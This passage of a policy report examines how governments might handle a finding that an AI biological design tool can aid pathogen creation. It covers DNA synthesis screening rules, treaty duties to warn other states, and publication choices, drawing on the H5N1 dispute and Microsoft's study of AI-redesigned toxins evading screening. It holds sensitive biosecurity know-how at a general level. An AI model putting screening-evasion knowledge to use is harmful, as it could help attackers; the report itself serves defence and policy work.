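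The proposal assumes that the most dangerous abilities will come from experiments that measure what a virus does, because its genetic sequence alone is a poor guide to how it will behave. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to hold but say it needs more testing. Several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and a great deal of sequence data is public. If sequences turn out to be enough, controlling new experimental results will achieve much less. One country's controls would also fail if laboratories elsewhere published similar data.

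These measures could limit how much more dangerous the copies in Case C can be made by their owners, but they would not make the copies safer than they are now.

### Screening DNA orders

To use a design from the Case C tool, someone has to make the DNA or RNA it describes. Laboratories usually order this from a specialist supplier, though some now make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Under synthesis screening, the supplier's software compares each order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and what the order is for, then fills, refuses or reports the order. The supplier doesn't need to know which AI tool produced the sequence, so screening works equally well whether the tool is hosted or has been copied.

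The main technical weakness of screening is that many systems check for similarity to known hazards. Chan and colleagues warn that these systems may miss an AI design that has the same function as a known hazard but a very different sequence. One study has already demonstrated this problem with redesigned proteins.

Screening in the United States was voluntary at first. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and within a few years private groups had developed screening software for suppliers (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). A 2024 federal framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied.

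The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a supplier must do four things to qualify:

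- Run every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a screening system that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified.
- Check its customers' identities.
- Report flagged orders.
- Keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop nucleic acid synthesis machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test suppliers and screening systems by staging realistic attempts to deceive them. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of qualifying suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

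The policy does not apply to purchases made with private money. A student on a federal grant will have to use a certified supplier, but a privately funded start-up or a person working at home can buy from any company willing to sell. Suppliers with federally funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes scientists who identify further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves too much unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. It also does not address methods of altering a pathogen that don't require making its DNA from scratch. NIST has to do most of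 the work quickly, with no guarantee of funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University nevertheless calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

### Calls for a compulsory law

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other firms would have to operate. The DNA manufacturers' support carries more weight because they would bear much of the cost, though those that already screen would also benefit, since competitors could no longer undercut them by skipping the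 checks.

Congress has two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and machine maker selling to US or foreign customers, whoever is paying. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules. A law would also be harder to undo than the present policy, which a future president could revise.

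An American law could also affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if foreign companies had to screen to sell in the United States, many countries might in effect adopt screening without a treaty. The European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, and Britain and New Zealand have initiatives too.

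Even a law requiring screening would leave some risk. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, 28% of all suppliers would still miss it. Sentinel therefore also wants governments and suppliers to avoid revealing which companies would miss such orders.

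Monrad and colleagues now say that screening gene-length orders is not enough by itself, because laboratory methods have improved and AI agents may get past many current screening procedures unless suppliers update them. They are working on ways to screen shorter sequences and secure benchtop machines, and as far as they know, nobody works on this problem full-time. They are also starting work on other points where someone could notice an attacker, such as contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. If screening becomes much less reliable, they are prepared to prioritize it less.

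In Case C, officials should tell suppliers what general kind of sequence the tool can design, so they can update their screening software. This is probably the most useful thing a government can do in the first week, though it will not stop an attacker who uses a supplier that doesn't screen.

### Detection, vaccines and treatments

If someone makes and releases a pathogen, the damage depends heavily on how soon the outbreak is detected. A health service that detects it 12 days earlier will begin its response with one-eighth as many people infected, if infections double every four days. Hospitals, laboratories and wastewater monitoring can provide the first sign, and they work equally well whether the pathogen came from an AI tool or from nature.

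Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building layers of defence before AI's ability to help make weapons becomes undeniable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the US biosecurity system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness.

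Britain is setting up an organisation for this purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced in October that the lab would use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. It will be an independent non-profit and work with the national agencies for human health, animal health and defence science.

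The lab's budget of up to £300 million includes only £100 million of government money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. That may help the lab design vaccines and analyse outbreak data, but credits can't pay for clinical trials or factories. The lab will also depend on companies whose products contribute to the risk, so it would be a poor judge of whether one of their models was dangerous, which is a job for Britain's AI Security Institute.

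A finding can help health agencies prepare even when nobody can contain the tool. If the danger from the Case C tool mainly involves one family of viruses, officials can check whether hospital tests would recognise a new member of that family and whether existing drugs would probably work. They can't stockpile a vaccine against a design that nobody has made. Even the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome. Countermeasures are therefore no substitute for keeping dangerous tools out of circulation.

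### Whether such tools should be open

The researcher in Case C discovered the danger because the weights were open. The university had missed it, and someone using a hosted version might not have had enough access to find it. Open weights also let a small laboratory use a tool without passing identity checks or sending its unpublished data to a foreign company.

Defenders also need these tools. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might evolve and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, as Chan and colleagues describe. Filtering training data so that a tool performs badly on viruses can therefore weaken defensive research as well as attacks. The Global Risk Index found no need for immediate action on most of the leading tools (29 of 57).

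The case for limits before release is that a developer can host a tool for a year and still publish the weights later, but can't recall them once people have downloaded them. The risk also extends beyond novices. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some design tools could advance science and make deadlier attacks possible. Skilled users would gain most from such advances and are also best able to retrain an open-weight tool.

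Defenders of openness can reply that somebody else will soon build an equivalent, since design tools are so cheap to train. They are often right, so limits usually delay access rather than prevent it for good. But even a six-month delay is valuable if DNA suppliers use it to update their screening. Data controls could make the delay longer. They could also make open release safer in general, because a published model is less worrying if people can't get the data that would make it dangerous.

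Most biological design tools should stay open, but the few whose purpose or training data suggests a serious danger should get a brief check before release. RAND is developing a calculator to estimate a tool's risk from its features and release plans, but it will not certify tools as safe. A developer whose tool looks dangerous should host it before making it downloadable and let outside researchers test it thoroughly. Funders that require the check should also pay for the hosting.

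## Telling other governments

A check before release comes too late for the copies of the Case C tool that are already abroad. Governments of countries where people run those copies or order DNA can act only if someone tells them about the danger.

A government that knows the tool is dangerous has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when. A warning lets foreign officials protect people, but a foreign weapons programme, or anyone else who gets hold of the message, also learns from it that the tool is worth having.

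### Four messages

Officials can split a finding into four messages, which need not all go to the same people:

- that a danger exists, for example that an AI tool now gives real help with one class of pathogen
- which tool it is
- how somebody found the danger, meaning the tests or further training that revealed it
- how to defend against it, for example which general kinds of DNA order deserve a closer look

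A warning that says only that some AI tool is biologically dangerous is easy to send but of little use, because a health minister can't act on it, and it still confirms that AI tools can be dangerous in this way. If the warning names the tool, a government can ask for a takedown or look for users at home, but if the tool is open-weight, a malicious reader also learns from the name what to download. The test method lets a foreign laboratory repeat the test, but of everything a government could share, it is the closest to instructions for an attacker. Defensive advice helps almost every country and gives an attacker the least, though a list of what to screen for still hints at what the tool can design.

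Officials who get another government's advice without the evidence may ignore it, especially if following it costs their companies money. A second government that has repeated the test can vouch for the finding without revealing the method, which is a good reason to tell at least one capable ally everything.

| Recipient | What it could do with the information | How it could misuse the information | What to send first |
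|---|---|---|---|
| Government with authority over the developer | Ask the developer to restrict the tool | Delay, to protect the developer | Everything |
| Close ally with its own testers | Repeat the test and vouch for the result | Let the method leak | Everything, by secure means |
| Other countries with users or DNA suppliers | Update screening and hospital tests | Pass the tool's name to someone who wants it | Defensive advice |
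| Rival state | Protect its people and investigate its own users | Give the tool to its weapons scientists | Defensive advice |
| International body | Reach many countries at once | Little itself, but its member states may see whatever it receives | Defensive advice |

### What the treaties require

No global treaty clearly requires a government to tell others about a finding. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, comes closest, and four of its articles are relevant.

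Article III forbids states from transferring biological weapons to anyone or helping any other state make or acquire them, so a government that included working designs in a warning might violate the article. Article IV requires each state to take any necessary measures to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A government that knew a local tool was helping people make weapons and did nothing would struggle to show that it was complying. But the duty covers only action at home, so it does not require a government to warn anyone else.

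Article V fits better because it commits states to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems related to the convention's objective. A government could use it to open a private conversation about a finding, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify when a state must raise a problem. States can also call a formal meeting of all the parties, but Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022 used that procedure to accuse the United States, so other states would probably read a new request as another accusation.

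Article X gives states a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Poorer countries can cite it both to ask for defensive advice and to object to losing access to a useful tool. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August 2026 states had still not resolved their old argument over these exchanges. Some states wanted easier access to biological technology and expertise, while others stressed their right to refuse transfers that could contribute to weapons.

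The convention also has no inspectors. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group of its members that it has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group is due to make recommendations on verification and six other subjects to a review conference in 2027, but it had only five negotiating days left after the August session. NTI describes progress on a science and technology mechanism that would report to member states every year. Such a body could usefully discuss biological design tools in general, but annual reports would be too slow for urgent warnings.

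UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control related materials. Those materials include technology that could be used to design a weapon, but only if a treaty, an export-control arrangement or a national list already covers it. States report to a Security Council committee on the laws they have passed, but not on new dangers they have discovered.

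The International Health Regulations require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an event on its territory may be a public health emergency of international concern. Officials must notify WHO if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.

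The regulations define an event as a case of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A laboratory leak clearly counts. A finding arguably does too, although someone would still have to use the tool, make the pathogen and release it before anyone could fall ill. A state must report risks outside its own territory only if they show up in infected people, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods, so the researcher's government in Case C would not have to report anything.

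The regulations are still useful in practice because every participating state keeps a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. A government could volunteer defensive advice through that network. This route is less natural for the United States, which left WHO in January 2026.

Under general international law, a state that knows of a danger on its territory might also owe its neighbours a warning, by analogy with a 1949 ruling of the International Court of Justice. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and the court ruled that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned shipping. A court might not extend that rule to an AI tool, because the mines threatened any ship that passed, whereas a tool harms nobody until a person chooses to misuse it.

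### Two biological exercises

In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise for 14 senior figures based on a fictional pandemic. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists participants mostly from universities, companies and think tanks, including two from Chinese organisations. Only one, the director of a German military institute, appears to have worked for a government at the time.

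The exercise had three stages. In the first, an outbreak had spread to 13 countries and killed 821 people, and the virus showed signs of having been engineered. In the second, set four weeks later, investigators identified an extremist group that had posed as a biotechnology start-up and used biological design tools. In the third, set a year after that, about 60 million people had died, and the participants, now acting as an international commission of inquiry, had to recommend ways to prevent a repeat.

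The participants agreed that an official international forum was needed, because they thought the BWC and Resolution 1540 were ill-suited to such fast-changing technology. The forum would analyse threats and help states agree in advance which capabilities should trigger immediate action. Few wanted a new treaty. As a group, they rated managed access the most promising way to prevent misuse. They were sharply divided over international penalties, since some doubted states would ever agree on how to enforce them.

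Severance and colleagues suggest strengthening a forum that NTI itself runs for experts and policymakers. A stronger forum could help countries develop common safeguards, but it isn't an official channel and would be a poor place for a secret warning. The exercise also started with people already ill, when the health regulations clearly applied, so participants didn't have to decide whether to warn other countries about a tool that had hurt no one.

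*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran on a related scenario with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' advice to the US government depended on a few judgements, including whether restricting AI models would be more fruitful than pursuing particular actors. The published summary does not give the number who took each side.

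That disagreement affects whom a government should tell. A government that wants to restrict a model has to inform the countries where the developer and the copies are, some of which may be unfriendly. If it wants to catch a group seeking a weapon, it may prefer to tell only a few intelligence services so that the suspects don't find out. In Case C, restriction can't achieve much, so the argument for pursuing actors is stronger. Defensive advice makes sense on either view, and so does better disease surveillance and early warning, which the RAND participants ranked as the most important capability to build.

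### Channels between allies

An intelligence alliance is the obvious way to share information about a group that is seeking a weapon. The closest such alliance is the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Members of these alliances usually can't pass intelligence on without permission from the country that supplied it. This rule protects sources, but it can also keep a useful warning from countries outside the alliance. The sender should therefore put the defensive advice in a separate document that recipients may forward.

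Testing institutes are better placed to judge the tool itself. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to work together on AI testing, and later that year their institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release, in tests that included biology. Hersman wants her proposed threat centre to build on this relationship and on the international network of AI institutes that began with a 2024 summit in Seoul. She thinks a fully joint centre would be too complex and slow to negotiate, and prefers links between national bodies that could later extend to the rest of the Five Eyes.

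The wider network includes countries outside the Five Eyes, such as Japan, France and Singapore. Its members can compare test methods, which would help a foreign institute repeat a test correctly, but not all of them have laboratories cleared for secret biological work. Ten countries and the European Union made the original commitments in Seoul, and China was not among them.

The Australia Group is made up of more than 40 governments, not including China or Russia, that coordinate export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Members tell one another when they refuse an export licence, so that a buyer can't simply try another country. In 2021 they agreed to control certain software for DNA synthesisers, which suggests that they could also agree to control a category of dangerous design tools. But the group decides by consensus, and its controls exempt software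 that is already public. In Case C, the group would mainly be useful for reaching officials who understand biological weapons and already talk to each other.

Export law can obstruct even exchanges between allies. Hersman says cooperation within the Five Eyes depends on the partners managing "the many export control challenges". The problem extends beyond the United States, as the Netherlands once required scientists to get an export licence before publishing flu research. Governments should arrange the necessary permissions before they have a finding to share.

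### What nationality-based restrictions do to allies

The June 2026 order against Anthropic required a licence for every foreign person, whether a British government tester, a Canadian vaccine researcher or a Chinese spy. A similar order after a biological finding could stop allied institutes from repeating the American test when a second opinion would be most valuable. It would also interrupt medical research in countries that the United States was asking for help.

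The longer-term damage might be greater. A government whose hospitals and laboratories can lose an American model overnight has a reason to build its own or to rely on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw but which may have weaker safeguards. It also has a reason to keep quiet if its testers find something dangerous in an American model, because the whole country could lose access if it reported the danger. Hersman already sees "profound knowledge gaps" between most states and the two leaders, the United States and Britain, and expects them to widen because foreigners have limited access to the leading models.

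Washington can avoid much of this by exempting allied testing institutes and named laboratories on the first day. In June the Commerce Department took two weeks to exempt a list of approved organisations, and the exemption covered only Mythos 5.

### Washington and Beijing

A warning system that left out China would miss some of the world's largest DNA suppliers, as well as many developers and users of biological tools. The US and China made some progress in 2026, agreeing at a Beijing summit in May to hold a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, China's commerce ministry said that officials from the two countries had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

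Xi Jinping then visited Washington and, by China's account, told President Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). After the visit, the two governments issued nearly identical statements announcing a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

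Details of the channel were still missing in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He also wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for that month.

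The word "incident" could cause the same problem here as in the American state laws. If it means that harm has occurred, neither government has to use the channel to report a finding that a tool is dangerous. Bessent's phrase "its models" is also narrow, since it may not cover a university's design tool and wouldn't cover one from a third country. The two governments could fix both problems by agreeing to also use the channel for warnings about dangerous capabilities, whoever made the tool.

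Chow reports that some former US officials favour the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States, so both sides will be careful about what they disclose. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. An official in Beijing who has received several routine messages is less likely to dismiss an alarming one as a trick.

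### Whether to warn early and widely

Warnings have given dangerous people ideas before. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda's weapons efforts, wrote in 1999 that the group had become aware of biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easily they could be made. A confidential message to 50 governments would reach fewer people than a public warning, but with that many recipients it may not stay confidential for long.

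Secrecy can also provoke a rival. The Soviet Union expanded a huge secret weapons programme after signing the BWC. Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the programme, said he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. If China discovered that Western governments had spent months privately testing a tool that designs pathogens, it might also conclude that they were secretly developing weapons. A short, early explanation of the tests' purpose could prevent that.

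How much a rival state gains from a warning depends on the tool. One participant in the Munich exercise argued that states don't usually lack the expertise to make biological weapons, so they need AI less. On that view, telling Beijing that a chatbot helps novices would give its weapons scientists very little but would help the Chinese police and health service protect everyone. The argument is weaker for an advanced design tool, which might let experts do something new. Even then, officials can send the defensive advice without naming the tool or describing the method.

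A warning might attract more attackers as well as improve defences, and a simple calculation helps to weigh the two effects. Suppose that ten groups are already looking for this kind of help and that each has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, which gives an average of 0.1 attacks. If a warning leads to better screening that cuts each group's chance to 0.6%, the world is safer unless the warning attracts at least seven more groups. If the warning doesn't improve anyone's defences, attracting even one more group increases the danger. These numbers are invented, but they show why defensive advice is the best thing to send widely and a vague alarm is the worst.

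The closest evidence from officials comes from cyber security. RAND, Britain's AI Security Institute and the research institute Mila ran exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 people in each (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The players acted as cabinet members while criminals used a hosted, state-backed AI model for attacks. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the cabinet lost the influence it had over the first developer.

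One of the main issues in these sessions was whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted countries or more broadly, including with potential adversaries. The players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. They also found that international negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun. A biological threat gives defenders more time than a cyberattack does, but a government would still be wise to work out whom to call before the finding arrives.

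A mistaken warning does damage too. After one positive test in the worked example for Case B, the chance that the danger was real was only 37%. If officials named the tool to 50 governments at that point and it proved harmless, they could ruin its developer's reputation and make those governments less likely to believe the next warning. Advice to check one kind of DNA order more closely does much less harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Officials can therefore send the defensive advice on weaker evidence than they would need to name the tool.

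### Whom to tell in Case C

Suppose the researcher in Case C works in Japan and the university is in Canada, with copies of the tool in Brazil, China, Germany and many other countries. The Japanese government should tell Canada everything on the first day. Only Canada has authority over the university, and it can ask that new users be required to apply before downloading the tool. Japan isn't in the Five Eyes, so it should send the message through the two countries' AI institutes and send the method separately by secure means.

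Japan should also ask Britain's AI Security Institute, which has already studied retrained protein models, to repeat the test on the published tool and a retrained copy. If testers in both countries independently get the same result, governments that never see the method will have far more reason to trust the finding.

Japan and Canada should give defensive advice before that result arrives. Within the first week, they could tell every government with a significant DNA supplier which general kind of sequence to watch for, without naming the tool. They can reach many of these governments through the Australia Group. To reach China, they would have to use their own embassies or ask Washington to pass the advice on, since only the United States and China share the new incident channel. Japan, Canada and China are all parties to the BWC, so Article V gives Tokyo and Ottawa a respectable reason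 to approach Beijing in private.

If the British test confirms the danger, Japan and Canada should then share the tool's name, first with countries whose police or intelligence services are likely to find someone using it. Nobody has a list of the people who downloaded the weights, so they may eventually have to tell almost every government. They should withhold the name until the main suppliers have updated their screening, unless intelligence suggests that a particular group is already using the tool. If the test is negative, they should tell every recipient so that suppliers can drop the extra checks.

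Canada might hesitate to warn other governments, perhaps because the university is prestigious or the government paid for the tool. The European players faced a similar conflict when the dangerous model came from a company that their own state had backed. Japan should therefore give Canada a date, perhaps two weeks away, after which it will send the warning itself. Once dozens of governments know, a journalist may well learn the tool's name, so the two countries should agree on a public statement before the warning is sent.

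## What to publish and what to withhold

In a public statement on the Case C tool, Japan and Canada could name the tool, describe the danger only in general terms, or release the full test results. More detail helps other scientists check the finding and prepare defences, but it also gives a would-be attacker more information. The evaluator in Case A and the scientist in Case B face the same choice if they want to publish their work.

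The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", distinguished several kinds, some of which fit AI findings closely. A working design for a toxin is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. The news that a certain sort of tool can produce such designs is an idea hazard, because readers can then try to work out the details. A warning can also be an attention hazard if it points people to something already public. For instance, anyone can download the Case C tool, but few people know what it can do. Omitting the designs from a report therefore removes only part of the risk if the report names the tool.

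### Between full publication and secrecy

A scientist or a government can change what a report contains, when it appears or who receives it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts that advises the US government, described these choices for flu research in its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The same choices apply equally to AI findings.

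| Option | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything | Nobody can undo it |
| Delay | Nothing at first, everything later | Somebody else may publish first |
| Redaction | That the danger exists, but not the details needed to repeat the work | Other scientists can't check the result |
| Unnamed tool | What kind of tool is dangerous | Users get no warning, and specialists may guess the name |
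| Access by application | A summary, with details only for approved applicants | Someone has to judge applicants for years |
| Classification | Nothing officially | It shuts out most scientists and can hide officials' mistakes |

People often combine these options. A developer might say nothing until DNA suppliers have updated their screening, then publish a summary and let people apply for the rest. The Global Risk Index gave totals for its riskiest tools but did not name them.

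NSABB also proposed four tests for deciding whether a result needs special handling:

- Misuse could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, treatments or other defences are missing, scarce or weak.
- Someone could misuse the result with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

A result need not meet all four tests, because extreme danger on one can outweigh the others. The answer to the last test can change quickly for AI findings. A paper that only an expert could misuse this year may help a novice in two years if AI agents can supply the missing skill by then.

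### The bird flu dispute

The best-known dispute over publishing dangerous biology concerned laboratory work on the H5N1 bird flu virus. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

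NSABB reviewed the papers that autumn and, for the first time, advised journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this advice on in December but could not make the journals follow it. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), NIH promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the full details. The editors would consider leaving data out only if flu researchers and the people tracking the virus could still get it.

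Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that WHO held a meeting of experts on the two studies in February 2012 and advised publishing them in full. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. By then Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Board members also saw unpublished data about the virus in nature and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific revisions.

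NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They expected little near-term benefit, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting's agenda was biased, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), a University of Minnesota news report.

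The vote is weaker evidence for openness than it looks. The secure access that NIH had promised did not exist, and board member Michael Imperiale said international discussions had found no practical way to share the details selectively. That left the board with an all-or-nothing choice, according to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). Some of the 12 might have preferred controlled access if it had been available.

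The US government accepted the board's advice in April. Collins (2012) argued in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information had to reach the people who could use it to prepare for a pandemic. Fouchier still could not publish, because the Dutch government required an export licence.

European export rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. But the exemption normally depends on researchers sharing their results freely. When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to leave out details to keep them from terrorists, their papers no longer met that condition. Dutch and US export controls then applied, which made it legally harder to share the details with flu researchers abroad.

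Fouchier first vowed to submit the paper without a licence, which could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, but later applied under protest. The Dutch minister for foreign trade, Henk Bleker, granted the licence on 27 April after weighing scientific freedom, health and safety, as CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports. *Science* published the paper in June, according to The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*.

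Fouchier's employer then challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence. This left unsettled whether the government had the right to demand one. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards. The government rejected the proposal in 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise.

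The lesson for AI findings is to arrange controlled access, including any export permission, before anyone has to decide what to leave out. NSABB's members similarly wanted scientists and funders to deal with such risks early in a project, not when a paper is ready to print.

### The Microsoft screening study

Microsoft had an access scheme ready when its researchers published a study of AI-designed proteins in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The danger came partly from freely available design tools, but the weakness the team could fix was in the software that screens DNA orders.

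In late 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann set out to learn whether AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software would miss them, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions.

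The team told defenders first, as in the coordinated disclosure that O'Brien and colleagues propose for AI. It worked confidentially for ten months with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and helped write and distribute software patches. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the team's paper, reports much better detection of the designs most likely to keep their function. The patched software still missed about 3% of variants.

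Nobody made any of the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that making them would be an important test of the danger but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025).

Microsoft then consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others urged restraint. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the compromise. The paper gives the main results, and IBBIS, the international biosecurity non-profit, controls the riskier data and software, which it has sorted into tiers by hazard. Scientists who want access must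 give their identity, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause.

The scheme also addresses three questions about redaction that Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) raised in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*: who counts as a responsible scientist, how the data would survive for future generations and when the withholding would end. IBBIS's committee decides who qualifies. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. IBBIS can release material once the risk subsides, but there is no fixed date, so release depends on somebody choosing to review the decision.

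The study shows that scientists, a journal and companies can manage a dangerous finding without a legal order. But the conditions were favourable because a partial repair was possible, the team could reach the companies that needed it, and Microsoft was reporting a weakness in other organisations' software. A developer that finds a danger in its own chatbot has more to lose by publishing, so a government can't assume that every company will be as forthcoming.

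In a 2022 study, an AI tool for designing drugs took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' criteria for nerve agents. The researchers published a warning but did not openly publish the structures, and they made none of the molecules.

### US powers over private information

Microsoft and IBBIS withheld the data by choice. If a private scientist insisted on publishing a dangerous finding, the US government would have few legal ways to stop it.

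US policy has favoured openness since 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy for federally funded work of this kind, officials are supposed to classify it, unless Congress has provided another restriction.

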